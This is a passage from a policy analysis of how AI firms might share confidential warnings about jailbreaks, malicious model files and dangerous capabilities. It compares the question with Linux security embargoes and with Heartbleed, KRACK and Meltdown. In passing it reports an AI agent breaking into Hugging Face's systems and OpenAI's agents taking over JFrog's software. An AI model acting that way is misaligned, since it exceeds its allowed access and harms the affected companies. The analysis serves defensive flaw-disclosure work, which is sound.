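A free rider also does less direct damage here than in many of Olson's cases. Telling a seventh firm about a jailbreak takes nothing away from the other six. The harm comes later, if the firms that send warnings begin to feel exploited and stop. A recipient that never sends a warning can still be useful. If Hugging Face removed malicious files whenever it was warned about them, few members would complain that it had not found any itself.

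Microsoft measures contribution in a similar way. Ten days after each monthly release, partners must give feedback on the information they received. After 30 days, they must report which flaws they built protections for, with data on how those protections performed. Partners who fall short risk suspension or expulsion. An AI community could ask an open-weight developer which models it had corrected, and ask a platform how many owners of derivative models it had contacted.

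A quota for warnings would be a worse test. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) recommended to Congress that sharing channels "focus on signal rather than volume". A firm required to send five warnings a year would probably send five even if some weren't worth reading.

### When the warning is about a competitor

A warning about an AI model often contains commercial information. If Google tells other developers that its unreleased model can plan a laboratory procedure, they learn both about the danger and how far Google has got. The Forum's agreement lets recipients use warnings only for safety and security, but nobody can enforce that limit on what people remember. A research manager who hears that a training method produced a worrying ability can hardly forget that the method works.

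Mistral sells models in competition with most of the Forum's members, so the worry applies to it. But the six members already compete with one another more directly than Mistral competes with any of them, so adding a smaller rival makes the problem only slightly worse. Hugging Face didn't seem like much of a rival until Nvidia moved to buy it.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates a sharper conflict. Many developers do it legitimately with their own models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

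Meserole gave Congress a more cautious account in June. He said competition law had made the Forum careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Both accounts can be true if the firms exchange some signs of suspicious activity but don't plan a joint response.

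This work has a real safety justification, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the members' lead over cheaper competitors. A company could share evidence out of sincere concern for safety and still benefit commercially, so outsiders have trouble telling which motive led it to share.

The conflict affects membership because the suspected distillers are open-weight developers. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. It would make no sense to tell a firm in Moonshot's position how Anthropic spots distillation, because the details would help the firm avoid detection. Hugging Face isn't suspected of distilling anything, but it distributes Kimi K3. If members shared their evidence with Hugging Face, they might expect it to take the model down, and it would have to choose between the warning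 community and one of its most prominent uploaders.

The members' interests are also mixed. MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026) reports that four of them, including Amazon and Google, publicly backed open models during the dispute over Moonshot. Amazon and Microsoft earn money by running other developers' open-weight models on their clouds, so they may want less distillation but not fewer open models.

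In written testimony to the Senate in April, Helen Toner (2026) favoured sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because these measures also work against threats other than distillation. But she warned that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks from governments and the public.

The Forum could draw a similar line among its own members by keeping distillation evidence in a separate channel. Mistral could then hear about a jailbreak without receiving the detection methods of companies it might one day have a dispute with. If everything goes through one channel, any firm that members suspect of copying will miss the safety warnings too, which will leave its users less safe.

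### What competition law allows

Competitors who exchange information can get into legal trouble if the exchange helps them fix prices or hold back products. Fear of this may limit sharing more than the law itself does. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers call their counterparts at other firms about a security problem, and that small companies find the legal review even harder to afford. Its writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but Meserole's evidence supports them.

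Companies had similar worries about sharing information on cyber threats. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. Many companies remained nervous, partly because an agency's statement doesn't stop private lawsuits. In 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protects such sharing, but according to Just Security, that law does not cover the newer risks from AI models. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and by August 2026 they had issued nothing specific to AI security.

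The bill, which two senators and two representatives introduced on July 23, 2026, would protect information sharing about six kinds of serious AI risk, including help with weapons and the loss of human oversight. A company relying on this protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The protection would extend to smaller developers outside the Forum. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

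Not everyone thinks new law is necessary. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies can already work together on safety in several ways, with varying degrees of legal protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Membership raises a separate legal problem, because a group that shares something valuable may break the law by keeping rivals out. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court struck down rules that helped newspapers keep competitors out of a shared news service. The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a retailers' buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It held that such an exclusion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or sole control of something rivals need to compete.

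No one knows how a court would apply these cases to AI warnings. The six members together clearly have market power. But Mistral has sold models for years without the Forum's warnings, which suggests that it doesn't need them to compete. Mistral's case would be stronger if business customers began to insist on suppliers that receive the warnings.

A rule against all open-weight developers would be especially awkward to defend, since Meta is a member and releases weights. The Forum would be much safer applying written criteria to everyone, and it already has some.

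Political suspicion is another reason to admit a few smaller firms. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sharing jailbreaks is far more modest, but six of the richest technology companies exchanging secrets under legal protection will attract the same accusation. Including smaller firms would help to answer it.

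Mistral's nationality could also be an obstacle because of export controls. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on these controls as well as on antitrust. In summer 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. A lawyer might have to approve a technical warning about what a restricted model can do before it went to a French company, and the review could use up most of the time that early notice is supposed to provide.

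### Careful members or fewer members

One reply is that who the members are matters more than how many there are, and the leak formula supports this. Suppose a group has six members, five with a 0.5% chance of leaking a warning and one with a 20% chance. The group's overall risk is 22%, compared with 18% for a group of 40 members who each have a 0.5% chance, so rejecting one risky applicant can do more for secrecy than rejecting 34 careful ones.

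Microsoft's admission rules are meant to identify bad applicants. A company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that it can protect Microsoft's data, and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. It can't sell products for attacking networks. It must also use what it receives to build its own protections, which excludes firms that only want the information.

None of these rules concerns whether a company gives its software away. Under an AI version, members would be cautious about Moonshot because of China's reporting law, and equally cautious about a Chinese developer of closed models. The ban on attack tools would be harder to apply to AI. Hugging Face doesn't make uncensored models, but it distributes thousands of them, and members would have to decide whether that breaks the ban. Amazon and Google also host models, so they might not want the ban read too broadly.

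Liability gives senders only weak protection. Expulsion is the only publicly known penalty for a MAPP leak, and experts told The Wire China that Microsoft can do little more to punish leakers without help from Washington. A contract with Mistral or Hugging Face would probably be easier to enforce, since both have a lot of business to lose in countries where an American company can sue. But a sender can't enforce a contract without knowing who leaked. Microsoft identified DPTech within about two months, while the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 never led to a public finding against a named partner. Senders could give each recipient a slightly different version of a warning so they can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works for documents and code, but not for an idea that someone passes on in conversation.

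A record of contribution is the hardest thing for an outsider to show, because most of the sharing that would prove it happens inside communities the outsider hasn't joined. Hugging Face's discretion after the July breach is the start of such a record. Mistral's two public advisories show that it can tell customers about problems in its own products, but not that it can handle other people's secrets.

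The reply works well against leaks and reasonably well against free riding, but less well for candour. A member may trust Mistral's security team completely and still not want to describe its own best unreleased model to Mistral, because vetting doesn't stop them from being competitors. Members might also be less candid in a larger group, even if every newcomer were impeccable.

The Forum could measure this effect better than anyone else when it tries sharing with non-members. It could count the warnings each member sent in the six months before and after the first newcomer arrived, and have someone grade their seriousness. That would provide the first real evidence on whether adding a seventh recipient makes the other six share fewer warnings or less serious ones.

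## How open-source software handles secret advance warnings

Red Hat, SUSE, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft all receive secret warnings about flaws in Linux through a private mailing list called linux-distros, even though they compete for many of the same customers. The list's members produce distributions, which are complete operating systems assembled from Linux and many other open-source programs. The list is probably the closest precedent for warning a firm like Mistral, because most members publish their software, including fixes, for anyone to read and copy.

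### Who gets on the list

The security project Openwall runs the list and publishes its rules. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 distributions as members. Four other systems, including FreeBSD and Oracle Solaris, belong to a slightly wider list for flaws that affect more than Linux.

An applicant must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall reasons that a week's head start does little for users of a distribution that is very slow to repair flaws. A distribution that only rebuilds another one usually doesn't qualify, since it would have to wait for the original's repair anyway. Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on Openwall's public security list, must vouch for the applicant. The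 discussion of each application is public.

Openwall cares about secrecy, as FIRST does, but it seems to put more weight on whether the applicant's users would end up safer.

Members also have to do some of the work. The policy lists about twenty jobs, most with one member in charge and another as backup, though a few of the backup positions are vacant. Red Hat develops fixes, Ubuntu tests proposed patches and looks for the same mistake in other programs, and Amazon watches public channels for signs of a leak. A member can therefore be useful without discovering a flaw, so assigning jobs looks like a better way to prevent free riding than requiring a quota of warnings.

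### What members may do with a warning

Whoever reports a flaw to the list must propose a date for making it public. The longest embargo allowed is 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. On the agreed date, the reporter must publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw. The reporter can hold back code that exploits it for up to about 30 more days.

In practice, most embargoes are short. Openwall (2026) recorded 139 embargoed reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. Some ran past the limit, in several cases because nobody posted the public notice on time. The longest, for a report described as "AI slop" in the eventual public notice, lasted 58 days, although the reporter had asked for 90.

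Until the date arrives, members may tell only colleagues who need to know. They may use the information to prepare a fix for their distribution's users and, in rare extreme cases, to protect the systems those users' security depends on. Openwall describes this as TLP:AMBER with an extra restriction, because members can't tell customers or the rest of their own company. They also can't send customers a fix, even if they don't explain what it's for. Amazon's Linux team, for example, normally couldn't share a warning with Amazon's cloud business.

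Members of linux-distros receive the information mainly so that they can protect downstream users. The Forum's agreement has nearly the opposite emphasis, focusing on the recipient's own systems.

Openwall's policy has no explicit rule for expelling members. A member that leaks must immediately tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. Openwall can still remove members. The policy page's edit history shows that it took Chrome OS off the list in July 2025 but records no reason (Openwall, 2025).

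OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, normally gives operating-system distributions about two weeks' notice of serious flaws. Under its *Security Policy*, it can stop notifying organisations that leak or that "over time do not add value". It also notifies projects derived from its own code that have many users and a reciprocal arrangement with it. This is the closest thing in software to a rule for derivative AI models, though applied to them it would cover only a few popular ones.

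### Heartbleed

OpenSSL first published its internal rules in 2014. According to Threatpost, the published version grew out of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read data from a server's memory without leaving a trace.

Google had written a patch for the Heartbleed flaw by March 21, 2014, but it didn't tell OpenSSL until April 1, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. CloudFlare, an OpenSSL user that protects and delivers other companies' websites, said it had repaired its servers on March 31, the day before OpenSSL's own developers heard about the flaw. Akamai, which runs a similar service, made its repair on April 4, and Facebook also had early notice.

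Red Hat learned of the flaw late on April 6 and emailed other distributions early the next morning. SUSE and FreeBSD were among the few that answered in time. OpenSSL went public that day because a Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, had independently found the flaw, and OpenSSL feared that attackers had too.

Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Ubuntu and Australia's national response team received no warning before publication. Some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours afterwards.

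Google refused to name the companies it had told. People close to Silicon Valley's security teams thought CloudFlare and Facebook had learned of the flaw because their engineers regularly talked to Google's. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and doubted that eleven extra days mattered much for a flaw that had existed for two years. He also said that formal groups "always leak like sieves", and that the best sharing happens between individuals who trust each other.

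Gray is probably right that Google should have been free to fix its own servers. The argument for relying on personal trust is weaker, because the list of recipients then depended on who knew whom. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users but was apparently left off the list because it lacked the right contacts.

Something similar could happen in AI without anyone breaking a rule. For example, Google could find a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model and tell the other Forum members. Amazon and Microsoft would then protect the copies they run for customers, while Together AI would keep serving the vulnerable model and the model's developer would be the last to hear.

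The Register (2014) reported that OpenSSL's 2014 policy barred recipients of advance notice from using it in their marketing. A similar ban would be sensible for AI warnings, because customers might otherwise choose suppliers by whether they belong to the warning community.

OpenSSL has widened its list only slowly. In 2020 it decided that it could also notify its premium support customers. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) gave two reasons for caution. More recipients make a leak more likely, and each recipient takes up the sender's time, which the simple leak formula leaves out. Patches often change up to the last minute as testers respond, so early notice means many separate conversations. A sender dealing with 40 recipients may take longer to finish the repair.

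### KRACK

KRACK is a better comparison than Heartbleed for a transferable flaw in AI models. Heartbleed was a mistake in one program, while KRACK was a flaw in the Wi-Fi standard itself. It affected any product that followed the standard correctly, so many competing developers had to repair the same weakness at once.

Mathy Vanhoef, the researcher who found it, started notifying vendors around July 14, 2017, and wrote to OpenBSD, a security-focused open-source operating system, the next day. His tentative deadline was the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that writing a fix and then having to hold it back for a month is very discouraging for a developer. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release its fix without explaining what it was for.

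Vanhoef then realised how many products the flaw affected and brought in CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such disclosures. CERT/CC sent a broad notification to vendors on August 28. OpenBSD released its fix on August 30, and the flaw became public on October 16.

For 47 days, anyone could have compared OpenBSD's new code with the old and worked out the flaw while other vendors were still preparing fixes. It is unknown whether anyone did. Vanhoef later called the compromise a bad decision and said OpenBSD would receive future notices closer to the end of an embargo.

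OpenBSD has a reasonable defence. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Reprimanded for Patching Krack Attacks Vulnerability*, pointed out that August 30 matched the deadline Vanhoef had first proposed. On this reading, OpenBSD kept to the original schedule while everyone else's moved.

Something similar had happened that spring with Stack Clash, a group of memory flaws discovered by the security company Qualys. OpenBSD released a fix on May 18, one day after the private list heard about the problem, according to *Embargoes handling*, a critic's record of the project on isopenbsdsecu.re. The embargo was originally due to end on May 30 and was later extended to June 19 at Red Hat's request. When someone asked whether a member had broken the embargo, Qualys (2017) explained that OpenBSD wasn't on the list, so the company had contacted it separately. A sender who negotiates separately with an outsider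 can end up with two embargoes on the same secret, which then stays secret only until the shorter one ends.

These disputes arise because an open-source project normally can't release a fix without showing it to everyone, including attackers. Openwall deals with this by having members prepare their fixes in private and release them together. If a fix is already in a public code repository, Openwall generally treats the flaw as public too.

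Some developers find that rule hard to accept. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wanted to put security fixes into the public code before each release because this made the releases better. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), the maintainer says the distributions refused advance notice on those terms and would get none until they changed their minds. Openwall now makes an exception for curl's low- and medium-severity flaws, and the distributions get advance notice again. In June 2026, curl sent the list a single notice covering 18 advisories, a week before publishing them.

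In May 2026, a public patch helped end an embargo early. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported two Linux flaws, known as Dirty Frag, and sent the patches to a public developers' list. On May 7 he gave the private list the details and asked for a five-day embargo. Someone unconnected with him, who had apparently noticed one of the public patches, published the details that day, ending the embargo after four hours. One flaw still had no patch in Linux itself, and the distributions had no fixes ready for their users, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

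### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Cloud companies had particular reason to worry, because their customers share machines. Digital Journal reports that Intel, the largest maker of the affected chips, learned of the flaws in June 2017 and then told its "Tier 1" cloud customers. Other groups heard much later, as Edge (2018), in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, reported from a panel of developers:

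| Who | When they heard |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Months before publication (Google had found the flaws) |
| Linux kernel maintainers | Around late October 2017 |
| FreeBSD and its relatives | Around Christmas, about eleven days before publication |
| Smaller cloud companies | At publication, in early January 2018 |

The companies had planned to publish the flaws on January 9. Leaks forced them to publish on January 3, according to Canalys' *Cloud service providers face Meltdown and Spectre*. Public patches were again partly to blame. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, normally resists changes that make Linux slower. Outsiders noticed that he was accepting them and guessed that something was badly wrong.

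DigitalOcean, OVH, Linode and three other smaller cloud companies then worked together on a response, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Exoscale, which joined them, complained in its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* that Intel had left nearly everybody uninformed. At that point, only one of Exoscale's sites was protected against all the published flaws. Another small firm, Divio, put its customers' websites into read-only mode while it waited for fixes.

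Kees Cook, a Google engineer who had known early, told the panel that the embargo had been fairly successful. It held for about six months, and if the news had broken in July, the world would have waited months for any fix. He said the failure was in who got notified. This seems right to me about Meltdown, but the Spectre repairs are a weaker argument for secrecy.

Developers had to write the patches in private, because mentioning "speculative execution" in public would have revealed the flaw. When the embargo broke, some of the patches turned out not to fix what they were supposed to.

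Who got early notice had little to do with who needed it. Small cloud companies also rented shared machines to strangers and had fewer engineers to improvise a defence. Jonathan Corbet, the panel's host, added that telling only the largest providers puts the others at a competitive disadvantage. Specialist inference providers outside the Forum are now in roughly the same position as DigitalOcean in 2017.

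### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

The software precedent is under strain because AI tools now find so many flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a seemingly endless stream of AI-assisted reports to the open-source projects he works on. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer replying under the same title, wrote that maintainers of Linux and of three major programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

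The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time. A second researcher reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did.

Developers still use embargoes, though. Members of Openwall's lists handled 22 embargoed reports in October 2026, compared with seven in January and February combined. Keeping a flaw secret for a few days still seems worthwhile in many cases, but a sender can no longer count on months of secrecy. If AI tools become as good at finding jailbreaks as they are at finding software bugs, the same will apply to warnings about models.

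### Where the comparison fails

Some AI warnings are about ordinary software and fit the existing system without changes. In March 2026, someone reported a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails through Openwall's list, and the embargo lasted about two weeks. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to handle this way.

A software embargo can end when the fix is ready, but a jailbreak may never be fully fixed. Updating OpenSSL removes Heartbleed from a server, whereas a model retrained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. Meltdown is a more useful comparison because nobody could replace all the affected processors, so developers had to work around the flaw in software. A filter against a jailbreak is a similar workaround. It is imperfect, but a provider can install it within days, so a short embargo still makes sense.

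This approach makes much less sense for a capability of concern. Openwall wants only warnings that members can act on within the embargo, and it requires full publication afterwards. A developer who learns that released weights give real help with biological weapons can do little in 14 days, and publishing the details would help people seeking such weapons. Openwall also tells people not to report anything they want kept private forever, but someone reporting this kind of capability might want permanent secrecy.

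A secret is also harder to keep the longer it must last. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking each week, independently of the others. Six recipients then have about a 0.6% chance of at least one leak in a week, but a 46% chance over two years. The rate is made up, but the risk of a leak does grow with time, so each additional recipient of a capability warning adds more risk than one would expect from the linux-distros record.

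Open-source software and open-weight models also differ in how easily developers can reach downstream users. OpenSSL argues that telling vendors is the best way to protect most affected websites, because they get its software from a vendor, usually with the operating system. Twenty distributions can therefore reach a very large number of machines. Open-weight models have no equivalent intermediary, and their developers often don't know who has modified or is running them. Neither distributions nor open-weight developers can recall old copies, but a distribution usually has a working update channel to its users.

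As a developer, Mistral is more like OpenSSL than like a Linux distribution. Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the developers of the affected software before they tell the list, and requires this for flaws in Linux itself. Under that practice, Mistral would hear about a flaw in its own model without joining a warning community. Membership would matter for flaws first found in another firm's model.

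An open-weight developer such as Mistral could probably release corrected weights during an embargo at less risk to other developers than OpenBSD's KRACK patch created. That patch was readable code, whereas corrected weights are billions of slightly different numbers, and nobody can identify a jailbreak by reading them. An attacker could run many prompts through both versions and look for changes, but that is much more work than reading a patch. A separate filter would reveal more than corrected weights. This assessment is an inference from how the files work, and it would be worth testing before anyone relied on it.

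### Which rules to borrow

The ten-day rule would adapt well to an AI warning community. An applicant could show how quickly it had dealt with earlier jailbreaks or malicious files, and how many people outside the company its response had protected. Together AI could point to filters on its own servers, if it had installed any. Hugging Face could make a good case for receiving warnings about malicious files, but a poor one for receiving warnings about jailbreaks. Neither company would have to be a frontier developer, and it wouldn't matter whether they published weights.

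Openwall's restriction on use is also worth copying, with one change. AI companies should be free to protect their own servers during an embargo, because their customers often use the models there. But if a recipient runs someone else's model, the model's developer should be warned no later than the recipient. This rule would have prevented some companies from learning of Heartbleed before OpenSSL's developers did.

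A 14-day limit would suit jailbreaks and malicious files, which other people are likely to find anyway, but not capabilities of concern, where the argument for telling very few people is strongest.

Heartbleed and Meltdown support telling more of the affected companies sooner, but after KRACK, Vanhoef chose to tell OpenBSD, the most open developer, later. Later notice is reasonable for a model whose weights are already public, and a few days would be enough to prepare a filter and an advisory. It would be a mistake for a developer that is about to release weights, because OpenBSD could still repair its users' machines after the embargo ended, while the developer could not repair copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

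## Forms of inclusion short of full membership

An AI warning community could include Mistral or Hugging Face in at least four ways without making them full members, whereas a Linux distribution is either on Openwall's list or off it. The Forum could give outsiders only some types of warning. It could send warnings to a neutral centre that works out who else needs them. The outsiders could run a separate community with an agreed link to the Forum, or everybody could join one broad exchange.

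Three hypothetical warnings help compare these designs. In the first, Anthropic finds a passage that jailbreaks its own model, Mistral's, and several other open-weight models, and asks recipients to keep it secret for a week. In the second, Google finds that an unreleased model gives real help with biological weapons. It writes a test for that ability three weeks before Mistral plans to publish the weights of a model that might have the same ability. In the third, which is close to what happened in July, Hugging Face finds an AI agent in its systems and recovers the name of a server, but doesn't know whose it is.

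No existing body matches any of the four designs exactly, so these entries are estimates:

| Design | The jailbreak | The dangerous ability | The break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by type of information | Mistral and inference providers get the passage on day one. Hugging Face gets a list of affected models near the end of the week. | Mistral gets the test, but not Google's results, before its release. Hugging Face hears nothing. | The members' security teams get the server name the same day. |
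| Neutral centre | Affected developers and providers get the passage a few days later, once the centre has checked it. | Mistral gets the test only if Google is willing to give it to the centre. | Likely owners of the server hear within hours or days, depending on who is on duty. |
| Separate community with a link | Mistral and Hugging Face hear when the Forum lets the warning cross, perhaps at the end of the week. | Probably nobody outside the Forum hears. | Hugging Face's own community hears the same day, and OpenAI hears once somebody passes it on. |
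| One broad exchange | Everyone hears on day one, including many firms that can't use the passage. | Everyone gets a vague notice, or Google sends nothing. | Everyone hears the same day, possibly including the attacker. |

### Tiers by type of information

Tiered access would require the least change, because the Forum's agreement already sorts information into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A firm could sign up for the types it can act on. Mistral and inference providers such as Together AI would receive information about jailbreaks. Hugging Face would receive signs of malicious files and attackers, and only developers of very capable models would receive information about capabilities of concern.

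Security teams often share information with a smaller group instead of their whole community. The manual for Trident, software for running private groups of security specialists, suggests sending some messages only to a smaller list, such as a "warroom" list for emerging threats. For an active criminal investigation, it recommends creating a new group of only the victims involved and closing it afterwards, and says such groups should be easy to start and end. An AI community could do the same for one flaw in one model, and include Mistral for a week without deciding whether it should be a full member.

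A sender can also leave sensitive details out of a warning, depending on the recipient's tier. Google's test, for example, is much less sensitive than its model's scores on that test. If Google sends Mistral the test and keeps the scores private, Mistral can check its own model while it still has time to delay the release. Mistral would also learn that somebody had a reason to write such a test, but this reveals far less commercial information than a description of what Google's model can do.

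The weakness of tiered membership is that senders must decide which list should receive each warning. OpenAI treated its agents' takeover of JFrog's software as a product flaw and told JFrog, but apparently did not warn any other developer about what its models had done. Tiers would not have corrected that mistake, because a sender who misunderstands a finding will send it to the wrong list. Requiring senders to send doubtful cases to two lists would help a little.

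Tiers should also limit only what a firm receives, not what it can report. Hugging Face could then report the server name to the members' security teams without hearing about Google's model.

### A centre that relays warnings

The best-developed proposal for a neutral centre comes from academic researchers and is unconnected to the Forum. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre, Appel and others, calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports of flaws in AI models and route them to whoever needs them, including developers, model hubs, hosting services, application makers and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaws after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. The paper has 34 authors, including people from Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft.

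Some of the same people have since built a tool for the routing. FLARE-AI, a website released on July 1, 2026, is described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Its form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The site suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should get the report, and the person reporting the flaw makes the final choice. Without such a tool, filling in forms to report one transferable flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so many people tell a single company or post the jailbreak on social media.

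FLARE-AI was a demonstration at its launch, and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the site also links to the system used for handling software flaws at CERT/CC, the centre that coordinated the KRACK disclosure. Specialists there review each report and, if it merits the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This review is useful because an automatic router can't tell whether a jailbreak is real or already well known, and a public form is bound to attract many worthless reports.

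A centre can keep the number of recipients small. If it passed Anthropic's jailbreak to eight firms, nine organisations would hold it. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.5% each, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4%, compared with 45% for a group of 120. But the centre would hold every unfixed flaw, which would certainly interest intelligence agencies, and a single break-in could expose them all.

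Forum members might not use such a centre. FLARE-AI is for people outside the companies, who lose nothing when a second developer hears about a flaw. A member such as Anthropic would be giving its research to a centre that might pass it to competitors. The centre could remove Anthropic's name, which would hide some of the commercial information, but recipients could often guess the sender, since there would be only six possibilities.

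The centre would also need help finding the right recipients. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute who advised the FLARE-AI team, notes that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't looking across all the vendors that might have the same problem. For open-weight models, Hugging Face's list of derivatives is the best record of who those might be. The platform would therefore be useful to the centre as a source even for jailbreaks that the platform can't fix.

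Google's test is a poor fit for this design because the proposed centre would eventually publish what it receives, and its staff would need the expertise and security to handle information about biological weapons. It would be more sensible to leave such cases to a few developers and a government institute that already tests models for abilities relevant to such weapons.

### A separate community: the Open Secure AI Alliance

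Firms outside the Forum have already started an alliance that could become a community of their own. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports 37 founding members, including Nvidia, Hugging Face, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Five of the Forum's six members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, were not among them. Neither was Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the model Hugging Face used to investigate the breach.

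The Alliance's two purposes are to develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents, and to argue that governments should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Confidential warnings were not part of the launch.

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 member organisations by August 4. (The article puts the number of founders at roughly two dozen, but The Next Web's figure of 37 comes from the names in Nvidia's announcement.) Amazon had joined by then and contributed software for building AI agents and controlling what they may do.

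The longer list of partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes Mistral, the inference provider Fireworks AI, and JFrog. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still not on it, so the Alliance has two of the Forum's six members. Together AI, Ollama, Moonshot and Alibaba are also missing. Many of the partners, such as Visa, Uber and DoorDash, mainly use AI in their own businesses. They could use a warning about a jailbreak to protect their own products, but it would do little to protect anyone else.

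Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's decision to stay out of the Alliance by citing concerns about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all models, according to The Stack. These objections have little to do with sharing information. As long as the Alliance also campaigns for open models, joining it means taking a side. Anthropic could more easily join a separate warning channel that took no position on how firms should release their models.

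Control of the Alliance has also changed. On September 2 it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects on which competitors work together (THE Journal, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*, 2026), which makes it less of an Nvidia project. But Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, in which it already held a minority stake according to Euronews (2026), so two of the Alliance's most active members will soon have one owner. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer.

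The Open Secure AI Alliance doesn't yet qualify as a warning community, because it doesn't seem to vet its members. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and governments to join through an online form. FIRST, by contrast, takes about seven months to admit a team. A Forum member would have good reason to hesitate before sending a new jailbreak to both groups.

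A link between the Forum and the Alliance would need written rules. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both, but they can't freely pass warnings between them because the Forum's agreement limits how members may use what they receive. The sender could state on each warning whether and when it may be shared with the other group. Anthropic's jailbreak warning might go to a vetted group within the Alliance on day five, which would give Mistral two days to prepare a filter. Mistral would get the warning later than it would under tiers, but the Forum wouldn't have to examine every company itself.

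In the other direction, the main drawback is delay. Hugging Face would tell the Alliance about the server name, Microsoft would see it and tell the Forum, and OpenAI would recognise it. Each step might take an hour on a weekday and a day on a weekend. Hugging Face could reach OpenAI faster by writing to all six Forum members directly.

Competitors have worked together in one body before. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* points to the Coalition for Secure AI, which began in July 2024 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among its founding sponsors. The coalition works on supply-chain security, preparing defenders and security governance, and states that it collaborates with the Forum. Drafting guidance together is much easier than exchanging unfixed flaws, but the coalition at least gives both sides a place to negotiate a link.

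### What the Alliance's draft would require

On August 4 the Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, therefore helped write the draft, three weeks after an AI agent broke into its systems. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, look for recurring failures and make recommendations based on them. It would treat open and closed systems alike.

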